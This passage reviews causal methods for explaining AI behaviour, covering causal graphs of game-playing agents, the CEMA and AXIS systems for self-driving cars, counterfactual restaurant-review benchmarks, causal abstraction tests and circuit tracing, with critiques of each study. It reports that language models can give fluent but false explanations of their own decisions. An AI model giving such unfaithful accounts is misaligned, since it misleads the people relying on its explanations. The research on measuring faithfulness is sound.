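In the maze example, if an expert left the floor off the list of features, agent A's choices would still match the pill's location in ordinary mazes, and a discovery method would probably draw an arrow from the pill to the choice. The expert's choice of features would then have built their mistaken belief into the graph. Adding the floor to the list would not be enough, because the floor always matched the pill's location and observation alone could not separate their effects.

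Ecologists face a similar problem with records of animal populations. A common method treats one species as a cause of another if its past numbers improve predictions of the other's future numbers. Suzuki, Yamamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series*, warn that this can differ from true causation when a confounder is unobserved. The same warning applies to CausalXRL, which also predicts later changes from earlier values. Unlike ecologists, though, its users can edit the game and run it again. Zhang and colleagues describe doing this once. They had blue produce more Heavy units, and one of these then destroyed a red Heavy unit, as the graph had suggested. Repeating such trials for every arrow would be a much stronger test.

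Even a correct graph would not show how the agent decides. Zhang and colleagues call their graphs "human-interpretable causal surrogates" of the agent's behaviour and say they don't aim to recover its internal reasoning or neural computations. Their *CausalXRL* slides describe the global graph as showing how the agent's behaviour influences the environment. Some arrows reflect the rules of the game, and others, such as one from red workers to red barracks, concern the opponent. Learning graphs from several agents playing the same opponent would help identify the arrows that reflect an agent's strategy, since an arrow that appears for only one agent is more likely to do so.

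### Changing the agent's actions at random

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random change to each action before the agent carries it out, and record the effect on the total reward. The randomness rules out confounders, as it did in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' image generator. The method then compresses everything that happens in an episode into a single number, *Z*, which has a linear effect on the reward. It chooses *Z* so that this model of *Z* and the reward responds to the random changes in much the same way as the real system.

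One agent had learned to swing a pendulum upright. The task is symmetrical, but the method showed that the agent earned higher rewards when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise. An expert drawing a graph from the rules would have had no reason to include this bias. For a simulated table-tennis robot, the method linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early. It also showed that balls near the outer edge of the table were harder to return, which was consistent with the positions of 400 missed balls.

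These explanations are heat maps over time, which someone still has to interpret, and Kekić and colleagues did not test them on people. They also explain why the agent succeeds or fails rather than why it chose an action. Changing agent A's movements in the maze would show that reaching the pill earns a reward, but not that the agent was following the floor. The researchers had to change what the agent saw to discover that.

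## Explaining a self-driving car by simulating alternatives

The two maze agents looked the same until researchers changed the maze and watched them again. CEMA, a system described in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), applies this idea to a self-driving car. It is designed to answer questions about the car's decisions by replaying the traffic many times with different outcomes. CEMA needs only a simulator that can continue a scene in various plausible ways, and has no causal graph. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues argue that a structural causal model of traffic would be hard to complete, might grow too large to use, and would need frequent rebuilding as the scene changed.

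A planning program called IGP2 drives the car. It predicts where each nearby vehicle is going, samples routes the vehicle might take, and searches for the manoeuvres with the highest reward. The reward has separate parts for journey time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination.

### From a question to a ranking of causes

CEMA produces two kinds of explanation. A mechanistic explanation cites what came before and brought the event about, which here means the behaviour of other vehicles. A teleological explanation cites a goal or purpose, which here means part of the planner's reward. CEMA finds both in five steps:

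1. **Roll back time.** It returns the scene to a moment before the action in question. To find goals, it goes back to just before the action. To find mechanistic causes, it goes back to the start of the car's previous action.
2. **Simulate alternatives.** It simulates 100 futures from that moment. The other vehicles' destinations and routes vary at random, in line with the planner's predictions.
3. **Record the results.** For each future, it notes whether the car takes the same action again and how much of each kind of reward it earns.
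4. **Rank the other vehicles' behaviour.** It describes each vehicle with yes-or-no features, such as whether it slows down or stops. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, then predicts whether the action occurs. Features with larger weights rank higher as causes.
5. **Rank the goals.** For each part of the reward, it subtracts the average in futures without the action from the average in futures with it. The part with the largest difference ranks first.

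CEMA carries out step 4 separately for the periods before and after the action starts. The same behaviour could make the action more likely in one period and less likely in the other, and a single average might hide both effects.

The planner is sometimes almost certain what a vehicle will do, which leaves few alternatives to compare. CEMA therefore makes unlikely options more likely before it samples them:

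new probability = (old probability + *α*) / (1 + *α* × number of options)

Gyevnar and colleagues normally set *α* to 0.1. If a vehicle had a 95% chance of turning right and a 5% chance of going straight, those chances would become 87.5% and 12.5%.

### Why the car changed lanes

In the main example, another vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car as both approach a junction, then begins to slow down. The self-driving car plans to move to the left lane, and its passenger asks why. CEMA can't interpret ordinary English, so the researchers wrote each question in code that gives the vehicle, the action and the tense.

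Some invented numbers show how the ranking works. Suppose the other vehicle slows down in 70 of the 100 futures, and the car changes lanes in 63 of those 70 but only 3 of the other 30. The odds of a lane change are then 9 to 1 when the vehicle slows down and 1 to 9 when it doesn't. The ratio of these odds is 81, so a logistic regression with only this feature would give it a weight of ln(81), or about 4.4. A vehicle whose behaviour made no difference would get a weight of about zero.

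In the real simulations, CEMA identified a shorter journey time as the main goal. The mechanistic causes included the other vehicle cutting in and then slowing down. A program that builds grammatical sentences turned these results into answers. CEMA first tells the passenger that changing lanes "will decrease the time to goal". If she asks why, it answers that the other vehicle will be slower than the car, and if she asks why again, that the other vehicle will slow down and turn right. If she asks what would have happened if the vehicle had not cut in, CEMA answers that the car would have gone straight.

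### When a good predictor is not a cause

Step 4 ranks features by how well they predict the action, and some features predict an action because they result from it. CEMA measures whether the other vehicle is "slower than us" partly after the lane change has begun. The car would have to slow to the other vehicle's speed if it stayed in its lane, but it can keep going faster if it changes lanes. The lane change therefore helps make the other vehicle slower than the car, so the feature would predict a lane change even if it had played no part in the decision. The answer here is still reasonable, because the other vehicle's own braking also ranked as a cause.

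The comparison of rewards has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues base it on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, but a planner may choose its action because of what other vehicles do. Suppose that going straight takes 20 seconds if the other vehicle keeps its speed and 26 if it slows down, while changing lanes always takes 21. If the car changed lanes only when the other vehicle slowed down, futures with a lane change would average 21 seconds and the others 20. Changing lanes would appear to add a second when it had actually saved five, because the other vehicle's behaviour would be a confounder. Avoiding this requires enough simulated futures in which the car stays behind the slow vehicle. The lane-change result was in the right direction, so confounding did not reverse it.

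### Checks against experts and in heavier traffic

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenarios for which IGP2's designers had already written explanations. In the three besides the lane change, the car turned right at a junction without stopping, entered a roundabout ahead of a vehicle that was about to leave it, and merged into a gap that a stopped vehicle had left. In five sample conversations, CEMA's answers agreed with the designers' explanations. This is evidence that the answers were true, because the designers know how the planner works. But it is not fully independent, because two of CEMA's creators had also helped design IGP2 and the researchers judged the agreement without a scoring system.

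CEMA still found the most important causes when traffic was heavier. The lane-change scenario, with two more lanes and 20 vehicles, had 180 features, most of them irrelevant, and two other scenarios had 16 vehicles each. Reducing the number of simulated futures to as few as five made the weights less certain, but CEMA still identified the right causes.

The weights changed little when the researchers imitated poorer predictions by raising *α* in stages to about 32. At that value, the 95% and 5% in the earlier example would become roughly 51% and 49%.

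If flattening the probabilities barely affects CEMA's ranking of causes, that is reassuring for anyone who wants to use CEMA with a less accurate simulator, but it raises a doubt about whether CEMA selects causes as people do. CEMA takes its selection rule from the counterfactual effect size model, in which the choice of cause depends partly on how common each condition is. A logistic weight mainly reflects how much a feature changes the odds of the action, and may hardly depend on how often the feature occurs. The ranking may therefore have lost some of the sensitivity to what is normal that made the psychological model fit people's judgements. Alternatively, these four scenarios may not contain the combinations of causes for which that sensitivity matters.

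### How people rated the explanations

In the user study, 54 people in the United States watched short animations and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. They wrote 408 explanations of the four scenarios. The researchers removed 26 that were uninformative or plainly wrong, then randomly chose 25 for each scenario from those rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality.

Another 200 people then rated, on a five-point scale, how well explanations accounted for the car's actions. Each person saw two scenarios and rated ten explanations for each, drawn from the 25 human explanations and five of CEMA's. For half the participants, CEMA's explanations appeared in bold, with a note that the car had generated them.

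The paper's main text concludes that people rated CEMA's explanations significantly higher than human ones when they were not highlighted. Its appendix contradicts this. The average ratings from its statistical model, for people with no experience of automated driving, were:

| | CEMA | Human |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA highlighted | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| CEMA not highlighted | 3.09 | 3.10 |

The main text gives −0.22 as the gap between human explanations and CEMA's. In the appendix, −0.22 is the drop in CEMA's rating when people didn't know which explanations came from CEMA. The main text also gives p = 0.21 for a difference of −0.16 with a standard error of 0.08, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.05. The 0.21 comes from a test of the overall difference between CEMA and human explanations.

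The study therefore supports the more modest claim that people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as good ones written by other people. This is still notable, since a program assembled CEMA's sentences from a ranking. But knowing that an explanation came from the car seems to have raised its rating for reasons unrelated to its content. The comparison also depends on which human explanations it includes, because the average ratings of individual explanations, including CEMA's, ranged from 1.54 to 4.11.

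CEMA is the most direct attempt so far to build human causal selection into an explanation system, but this study did not test whether causal selection made a difference, because no group rated explanations from a non-causal algorithm with the same vocabulary and sentence style. The human explanations came from ordinary viewers who had seen only a video, while CEMA could run the planner. The raters had also seen only the video, so they could judge whether an explanation was plausible but not whether it was true of the planner. They took no prediction test, so the results show whether they approved of the explanations, not whether they understood the car correctly.

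### What happened to trust

The same 200 people answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars, about half before seeing any explanations and the rest afterwards. The second group's average trust score was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale (p = 0.03). Everyone in that group had read both human and CEMA explanations, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA. Watching the car complete its manoeuvres may also have raised their trust.

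The p-value is probably too low as well. The analysis treated each person's nine answers as if they came from nine different people, although someone who trusts self-driving cars on one question is likely to trust them on the others. It also appears to have counted agreement with "I am wary of self-driving cars" as a sign of trust. Correcting that mistake would slightly increase the difference.

People who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also reported more trust, but there was no such link for human explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that CEMA may therefore be better at improving trust. But half the participants reported their trust before reading any explanations, so the explanations can't have caused it. People who already like self-driving cars may rate CEMA's explanations more generously.

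Trust remained low even after the explanations. Several participants wanted the car to drive more cautiously, and CEMA often justified risky-looking manoeuvres on the grounds that they saved time. For example, when asked why the car had not stopped to give way at the junction, CEMA answered that stopping would have made the journey longer. An honest explanation of this kind could reasonably lower a passenger's trust.

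### Letting a language model run the simulations

Gyevnar and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to explain the four scenarios from written descriptions. It found the right causes in two after repeated prompting and failed in the other two. CEMA's successor, AXIS, instead gives a language model access to the simulator. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) let the model add or remove a vehicle, change what a vehicle does, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. The model reads the result, drafts an explanation and chooses what to try next, for up to ten rounds.

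In a version of the lane-change scenario, the model simulates the drive without the vehicle that cut in, and the car stays in its lane. It then simulates the car staying in its lane with that vehicle present, which is less safe and less efficient than changing lanes. It also checks a third vehicle and detects no influence. The model's explanation is that the earlier lane change by the vehicle that cut in blocked the car's path and slowed it down.

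Passengers can ask AXIS questions in ordinary English, which removes one of CEMA's limitations. Unlike CEMA, however, AXIS does not calculate effect sizes. Its language model selects which alternatives to simulate and which causes to mention, so the psychological theory that inspired the procedure does not determine the answer.

The researchers tested AXIS with five language models, all released by early 2025, on ten driving scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, judged each explanation by comparing it with an expert's and using it to predict the car's goal and next action. Each cell in the table gives the result for the language model alone, then with AXIS.

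| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions, so explanations from the language models alone helped little. AXIS improved goal predictions for four of the five models, but most of the percentages have a standard error of about 10 points. The correctness scores are also biased towards AXIS, because Gyevnár and colleagues used whichever of its explanations the same judge had scored highest over several rounds.

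Claude 3.5 may be a poor substitute for people in judging whether explanations are human-like. It often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may not want. AXIS did badly when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle. The language models seemed to treat every driver as rational, so they never tried simulating an irrational one.

### Opaque driving policies

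In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar attributes people's mistrust of autonomous systems to the systems' reliance on accurate but inscrutable methods. The planner IGP2, by contrast, is interpretable (the "I" and "G" stand for "Interpretable Goal-based"). It has named manoeuvres, explicit goals and a reward divided into parts, so CEMA mostly had to choose among reasons that IGP2 already represented. A neural network that turns a scene directly into a path may have no separate quantity for journey time, so CEMA might have no true goal to report.

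Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, infer the goals from behaviour instead. They use recordings of human drivers, whose rewards are unknown. Their system simulates other actions a driver could have taken and finds reward weights that favour outcomes close to the real one. It then plans for that driver twice, once in the recorded traffic and once in a version where another driver did not take a particular action. If the two plans differ enough, it counts that action as a cause. It might explain, for example, that a driver slowed down because another car overtook them and they prioritise safety. But the method assumes that drivers act to maximise some reward. If it were applied to something like the Amidar agent, which had memorised its moves, it could attribute a sensible motive to an agent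 that had none.

The mechanistic half of CEMA's approach is easier to transfer because it requires only changing the traffic and running the policy again. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this with PlanT 2.0, a neural network with 41 million parameters that plans a car's speed and path. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each vehicle or other object in turn. They called an object relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. Smaller changes could result just from listing the objects in a different order.

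They compared these results with the network's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each part of its input and which many researchers use as explanations. On straight single-lane roads, a method that adds up the weights found the one relevant object 98.3% of the time. When two objects were relevant on a multi-lane road, it found only 48.6% of them. With a stricter threshold, about half the objects it picked out at junctions and about a quarter of those it picked out on straight roads were relevant. The weights tended to be higher for the vehicle directly ahead, even when that vehicle was leaving the junction and another was crossing the car's path.

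This is a direct comparison of a causal method with a non-causal one on an opaque model, although it measures fidelity and not whether people find the explanations human-like. The comparison also used removal to define the right answer, so attention could at best match it. Removing one object at a time can also miss relevant objects. If two slow vehicles are in the same lane and either would be enough to hold up the car, removing just one may change nothing, in which case the test would count neither as relevant. CEMA's random futures can change both vehicles at once.

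Other researchers apply similar tests to networks that drive from camera images. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) changes either a pedestrian, who should affect the network's driving plan, or the lighting, which shouldn't, and checks whether the plan becomes more or less cautious. In *DRIV-EX*, Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) develop counterfactual explanations for language models that make driving decisions.

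Some driving models produce counterfactual explanations without running a simulation. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained video-and-text models to state what would have prevented an accident, then choose an action. The training made most of them more cautious. One model's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on clips where the car should stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on clips where it should keep its speed. The researchers then hid objects in the videos. People changed their decisions only when the hidden object was a cause of the accident. The models had learned to talk about causes as people do, but they changed their decisions about equally often whether the hidden object was a cause or not.

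## Causal surrogates for language models

Language models in general, like Oh and Lee's driving models, can explain their decisions by citing causes that played no part in them. A language model is a neural network trained on human writing to predict the next word of a text, so it can produce fluent explanations of its decisions even when those explanations are false.

Choosing variables for a causal surrogate is also harder when the system is a language model. A loan model has an input called salary, and the planner IGP2 has a quantity called journey time, but a language model turns words into thousands of internal numbers that have no names. Researchers have taken variables from the subject of the text, algorithms a person might use for the same task, and patterns they find inside the network.

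### Counterfactual restaurant reviews

Suppose a language model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. Measuring how much the remarks about service matter requires two reviews of the same meal that differ only in those remarks, but a diner writes just one. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write the other. The workers started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable and changed the verdict on food, service, ambiance or noise to positive, negative or unstated, leaving everything else alone. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with a friendly waiter, and the rating rises from four stars to five. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text, and the majority label matched the intended change in 99% of the edits.

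The effect of a change is the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. The output is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating. Suppose the model gives the original review a 10% chance of three stars, 70% of four and 20% of five, and the edited review a 20% chance of four stars and 80% of five. The effect is −0.1 for three stars, −0.5 for four and +0.6 for five. An explanation method has to estimate these numbers without seeing the edited review. One measure of its error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true effect. Predicting no change in this example would give an error of √(0.1² + 0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.79.

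Abraham and colleagues tested several methods on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a simple baseline beat nearly all of them. The baseline finds a real review by another diner that has the verdicts the edited review would have, and runs BERT on it. It beat ConceptSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for concepts. The comparison was uneven, because ConceptSHAP and some other methods had no information about whether a verdict was changing to positive or negative.

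BERT also differed from people, more on service than on food. Changing the food from negative to positive raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predictions by 1.90. The same change in service raised human ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's predictions by 1.42. Someone who explained the model by imagining how they would rate the meal would be about right on the effect of food but would underestimate the effect of service by almost a third.

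### Causal proxy models

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used the edited reviews to train a causal surrogate. A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the model it explains and then learns to do two things:

- Given an ordinary review, it should produce the same output as the original model.
- Given that review plus a special marker meaning, for example, "service becomes positive", it should produce the output that the original model gives for the edited review.

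After training, the researcher can add the marker and see how the output changes, without writing an edited review. A second version has no markers and instead reserves a block of the proxy's internal numbers for each concept. To change the service to good, the researcher copies in the service block from any other review with good service. Training on many such swaps forces the information about service into that block.

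Both versions had an error of 0.45 for BERT, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier result. Much of this improvement came from training on reviews that people had edited. When Wu and colleagues trained the marker version on similar reviews by other diners instead, its error was 0.63.

The proxies also predicted ratings about as well as the models they copied, so Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the original. This partly reduces the mismatch between a surrogate and the model it explains. For an LSTM, an older type of network, the second version's error was 0.54 when explaining the original and 0.42 when explaining itself. But a proxy is a neural network as large and as opaque as the original. It can estimate how better service would change a rating without showing how the model arrives at the rating.

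Wu and colleagues looked for some of that missing detail by highlighting the words that acted through each block. In one review, the highlighted words were "loud" for the noise block and "friendly", "waiter" and "delicious" for the service block, although "delicious" has nothing to do with service.

Neither study asked people to judge an explanation. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled the reviews, but the explanations were lists of numbers that the researchers scored against the model. They resemble human explanations only in their vocabulary, which the researchers chose before running any method.

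### When language models write the edits

A language model can also write the counterfactuals in place of crowdworkers. Wu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, and for one of the models they explained, the method's error was 0.43, compared with 0.41 for a causal proxy. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) made it their main method in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a review and keep any confounding concepts fixed, then ran the model they were explaining on the edited review. They compared this with matching, which searches existing reviews for a suitable one and is up to 1,000 times faster.

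Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard, order-faithfulness. A method meets it if it ranks one change above another only when the first has the larger effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet the standard, provided that the approximate edits affect predictions, on average, as true counterfactuals would. They also prove that a hidden confounder can always cause a method that relies only on observed data to rank changes incorrectly.

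*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark where that requirement is harder to meet. It starts with a structural causal model of how a text is produced. In its data on job applications, for example, an applicant's gender influences her education and work experience, which influence how strong a candidate she is. GPT-4o then wrote a personal statement from these values, an invented persona and a template. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers changed the gender, recalculated everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the statement again with the same persona and template. A person asked to edit the statement instead would probably change only the words that reveal gender.

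The table compares similar methods on the two benchmarks, using an average of three error measures. The explained models differ, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact numbers.

| Method | Restaurant reviews (Gat and colleagues) | *LIBERTy* (Toker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the edit | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Existing text with the right concept values | 0.58 | 0.45 |
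| Most similar text, general measure of similarity | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Most similar text, measure tuned to the task | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Edits by a language model were the best method on the restaurant reviews but the worst of these four in *LIBERTy*, where they put effects in the right order only 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. The tuned measure of similarity was the best of the four in *LIBERTy*, at 74%, although it had been the worst on the restaurant reviews, where it did no better than picking a review at random.

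Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because people had written the correct answers, and language models are good at imitating how people edit short texts. If so, the earlier benchmark partly measured resemblance to human edits rather than accuracy about the model being explained. *LIBERTy* has its own bias, because the same artificial process produced both the correct answers and the existing texts that matching draws on. The prompts allowed knock-on changes, but the language model had to guess their size.

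Even the better methods missed things an applicant would want to know. When GPT-4o assessed the personal statements, the three most influential concepts were work experience, education and race. The tuned matching method listed age in place of race, and the language model's edits pointed to socioeconomic background. GPT-4o generally responded less to race, gender and age than the causal model behind the data implied, and Toker and colleagues think this is likely due to its safety training. In their simulated interviews with nurses about workplace violence, however, race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than it affected the true risk. As with the restaurant reviews, nobody rated the explanations or used them to predict anything.

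### Swapping internal values between two inputs

The effect of a concept describes a model's behaviour from the outside. Causal abstraction concerns what happens inside, and Geiger and colleagues present it partly as a safeguard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's workings. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if

*τ*(network after intervention *i*) = simple model after intervention *ω*(*i*)

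for every intervention *i* under consideration. Here, *τ* translates the network's internal state into values of the simple model's variables, and *ω* translates an intervention on the network into one on the simple model. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to young children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural simple model has three variables:

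- *first* = whether the first two shapes are the same
- *second* = whether the last two shapes are the same
- *answer* = "yes" if *first* and *second* have the same value

A small network can solve the puzzle with arithmetic. The one below simplifies a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. It codes a circle as 1, a square as 2 and a triangle as 3. It calculates *a*, the size of the difference between the first two numbers, and *b*, the size of the difference between the last two. It then computes

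score = |*a* − *b*| − 0.99 × (*a* + *b*)

and answers "yes" if the score is zero or less. The hypothesis is that *a* plays the role of *first*, with zero meaning "same" and anything else meaning "different".

An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on one input while replacing an internal value with the one it had for another input. The last row of the table shows the run on the first input with *a* replaced by its value from the second.

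| Input | *a* | *b* | Score | Network | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, circle; square, triangle | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Circle, triangle; square, square | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | no | no |
| First input with *a* from the second | 2 | 1 | −1.97 | yes | yes |

In the simple model, the swap changes *first* to "different". Since *second* is also "different", the answer should become "yes", and the network does answer "yes". Both inputs originally gave "no", so if *a* had stored the network's final answer, the swap would have replaced one "no" with another and changed nothing. The swap therefore rules out that possibility, which looking only at inputs and outputs could not have done.

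Researchers repeat such swaps for many input pairs and report the proportion of pairs for which the network's output matches the simple model's. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, calls this proportion interchange intervention accuracy.

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. When researchers trained a network on the shapes puzzle, they found no group of neurons that stored *first*. They located it after rotating the axes that describe a layer's activity, so that one new axis could combine many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training it to make the swaps come out as the simple model predicts, so the search optimises the same result that later counts as evidence.

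### Whether the test is too easy to pass

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search can use any reversible translation instead of only rotations, then under a few assumptions every network counts as implementing every algorithm that gives the right answers. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that its layers lose no information about the input, and that every possible output has some internal state that produces it. A powerful enough translation can work out both inputs from the internal states, run the algorithm itself, and choose a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The algorithm is then in the translation, so the network may contain nothing like it.

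Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, with the recipient's name as the correct next word. The simple model's one internal variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible translation, the swaps worked 100% of the time in language models whose connections were still random and which therefore could not do the task at all. With rotations, the swaps worked almost every time only once a model had finished training.

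Sutter and colleagues prove that a translation exists, but this does not show that researchers can learn it from limited data, and they describe the one in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Geiger, Harding and Icard also accept that a claim about what a network implements depends on which translations are allowed, and argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the issue. Many researchers use only linear translations, such as rotations. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does so explicitly because of Sutter and colleagues' result.

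Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear translations can also mislead. They tested whether Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If the model has an internal variable for the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable using rotations. With a slightly more flexible linear translation, the copying worked well.

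The researchers then found that the translation had joined two directions in the model's internal activity. The first differed between sums with and without a carry. The second, at right angles to the first, pushed the answer up or down by ten. Because the translation had joined them, copying a value along the first direction moved the model along the second. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. When they removed both directions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also join the carry signal to changes other than ten, which suggests that they had created the link themselves.

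Researchers found a translation under which the gender of a sentence's subject determined whether the next verb was singular or plural, which is an implausible explanation of how a model handles English. The carry explanation is more likely to mislead because it is how a person would explain addition, and a researcher who saw the swaps succeed would have had little reason to look further. These studies had no human judges. A researcher writes the simple model, often based on how people would solve the task, so any resemblance to human reasoning is built in before the test begins.

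### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has tried to find the variables inside the network instead of proposing them in advance. Its researchers described the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, where they applied it to a language model with 18 layers. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and another part called a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the information at each word. The method works as follows:

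1. **Train a substitute.** The researchers train a component called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the multi-layer perceptrons. It represents their activity with features, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is for each feature to stand for something a person can recognise.
2. **Build the replacement model.** They put the transcoder in place of the multi-layer perceptrons and keep the attention parts.
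3. **Adapt it to one prompt.** They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model for that prompt, along with the factors that rescale each layer's activity. As the summary *Paper of the Day* explains, the effects of features on each other then become linear, so they simply add up.
4. **Draw the attribution graph.** The graph shows how strongly each active feature and each word of the prompt affects later features and the choice of next word. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

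Suppose a feature receives 1.0 from an earlier feature, 0.6 from a word in the prompt and 0.4 from an error node. The graph then accounts for 80% of what activated the feature, and the 20% from the error node is unexplained.

According to Knowledge Atlas' summary *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement model with the largest transcoder chose the same next word as the original model on 50% of prompts. That is too low for it to replace the original on ordinary text. The version adapted to a single prompt matches the original's output because the transcoder's errors are added back in. This would produce a match however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

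The evidence has to come from interventions. A researcher sets a feature to a new value in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the graph implies. If the graph shows that a feature raised the probability of the next word, suppressing that feature should lower it. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a software library that produces these graphs, lists this kind of intervention as one of the library's three main functions. Intervening is a better check than comparing the substitute's outputs with the original model's, since a substitute could produce the right word through a different computation.

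Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. The error nodes are one reason the graphs are incomplete. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model selected which earlier words to draw on, which may be the most important step for some prompts. Each graph covers only one prompt, so it does not describe a general rule. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a paper on the library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

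Interventions can show that a graph describes a model accurately, but not that reading it helps anyone understand the model. Users of the library annotate the graphs themselves, much as people had to name the codes that Harradon and colleagues found in image classifiers. A graph of many features also doesn't resemble an explanation a person would give until someone groups the features and selects one or two causes.

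### Models' own explanations

Asking a language model to explain itself avoids the work of building a causal surrogate. If "human-like" means resembling what people say, the model's own explanations are probably more human-like than those of any surrogate described here, because the model learned to explain things from people. However, it is uncertain whether its explanations are true.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its answers to related cases. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a related case, with or without reading the explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. They also helped more than an outside observer's explanations would, which suggests that models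 have some information about themselves that others can't get from their behaviour. These results favour self-explanations, although a person may use an explanation differently from a second language model.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives the same kind of task to both people and language models, and has them make predictions before and after they see the explanations. Methods for estimating concept effects also have to predict what the model will do after a change, but they do so without a person having to understand anything. None of the studies of concept effects tested whether people predict the model better from a surrogate's explanation or from the model's own.

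Each kind of explanation can also be used to check the other. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a language model to identify the concepts in a question and change them one at a time, which shows how much each affects the tested model's answer. It then counts how often the tested model's explanations mention each concept as an influence, and measures faithfulness by the correlation between these counts and the effects.

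An invented example shows both the value of this check and a weakness. Suppose that changing an applicant's work experience alters 30% of a model's hiring decisions, changing race alters 10%, and changing hobbies alters none. The model's explanations cite experience 90% of the time, hobbies 20%, and race never. The figures for race reveal an influence that the explanations omit. Yet the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often they are cited is about 0.85, because experience has the largest effect and is also cited most often.

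## When people explain cars by their goals

Few researchers who build causal surrogates have collected human explanations to check whether their surrogates explain machines as people would. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand human explanations of self-driving cars and published them as the HEADD dataset. They wanted to know whether people explain the cars' behavior mechanistically, by prior causes, or teleologically, by goals.

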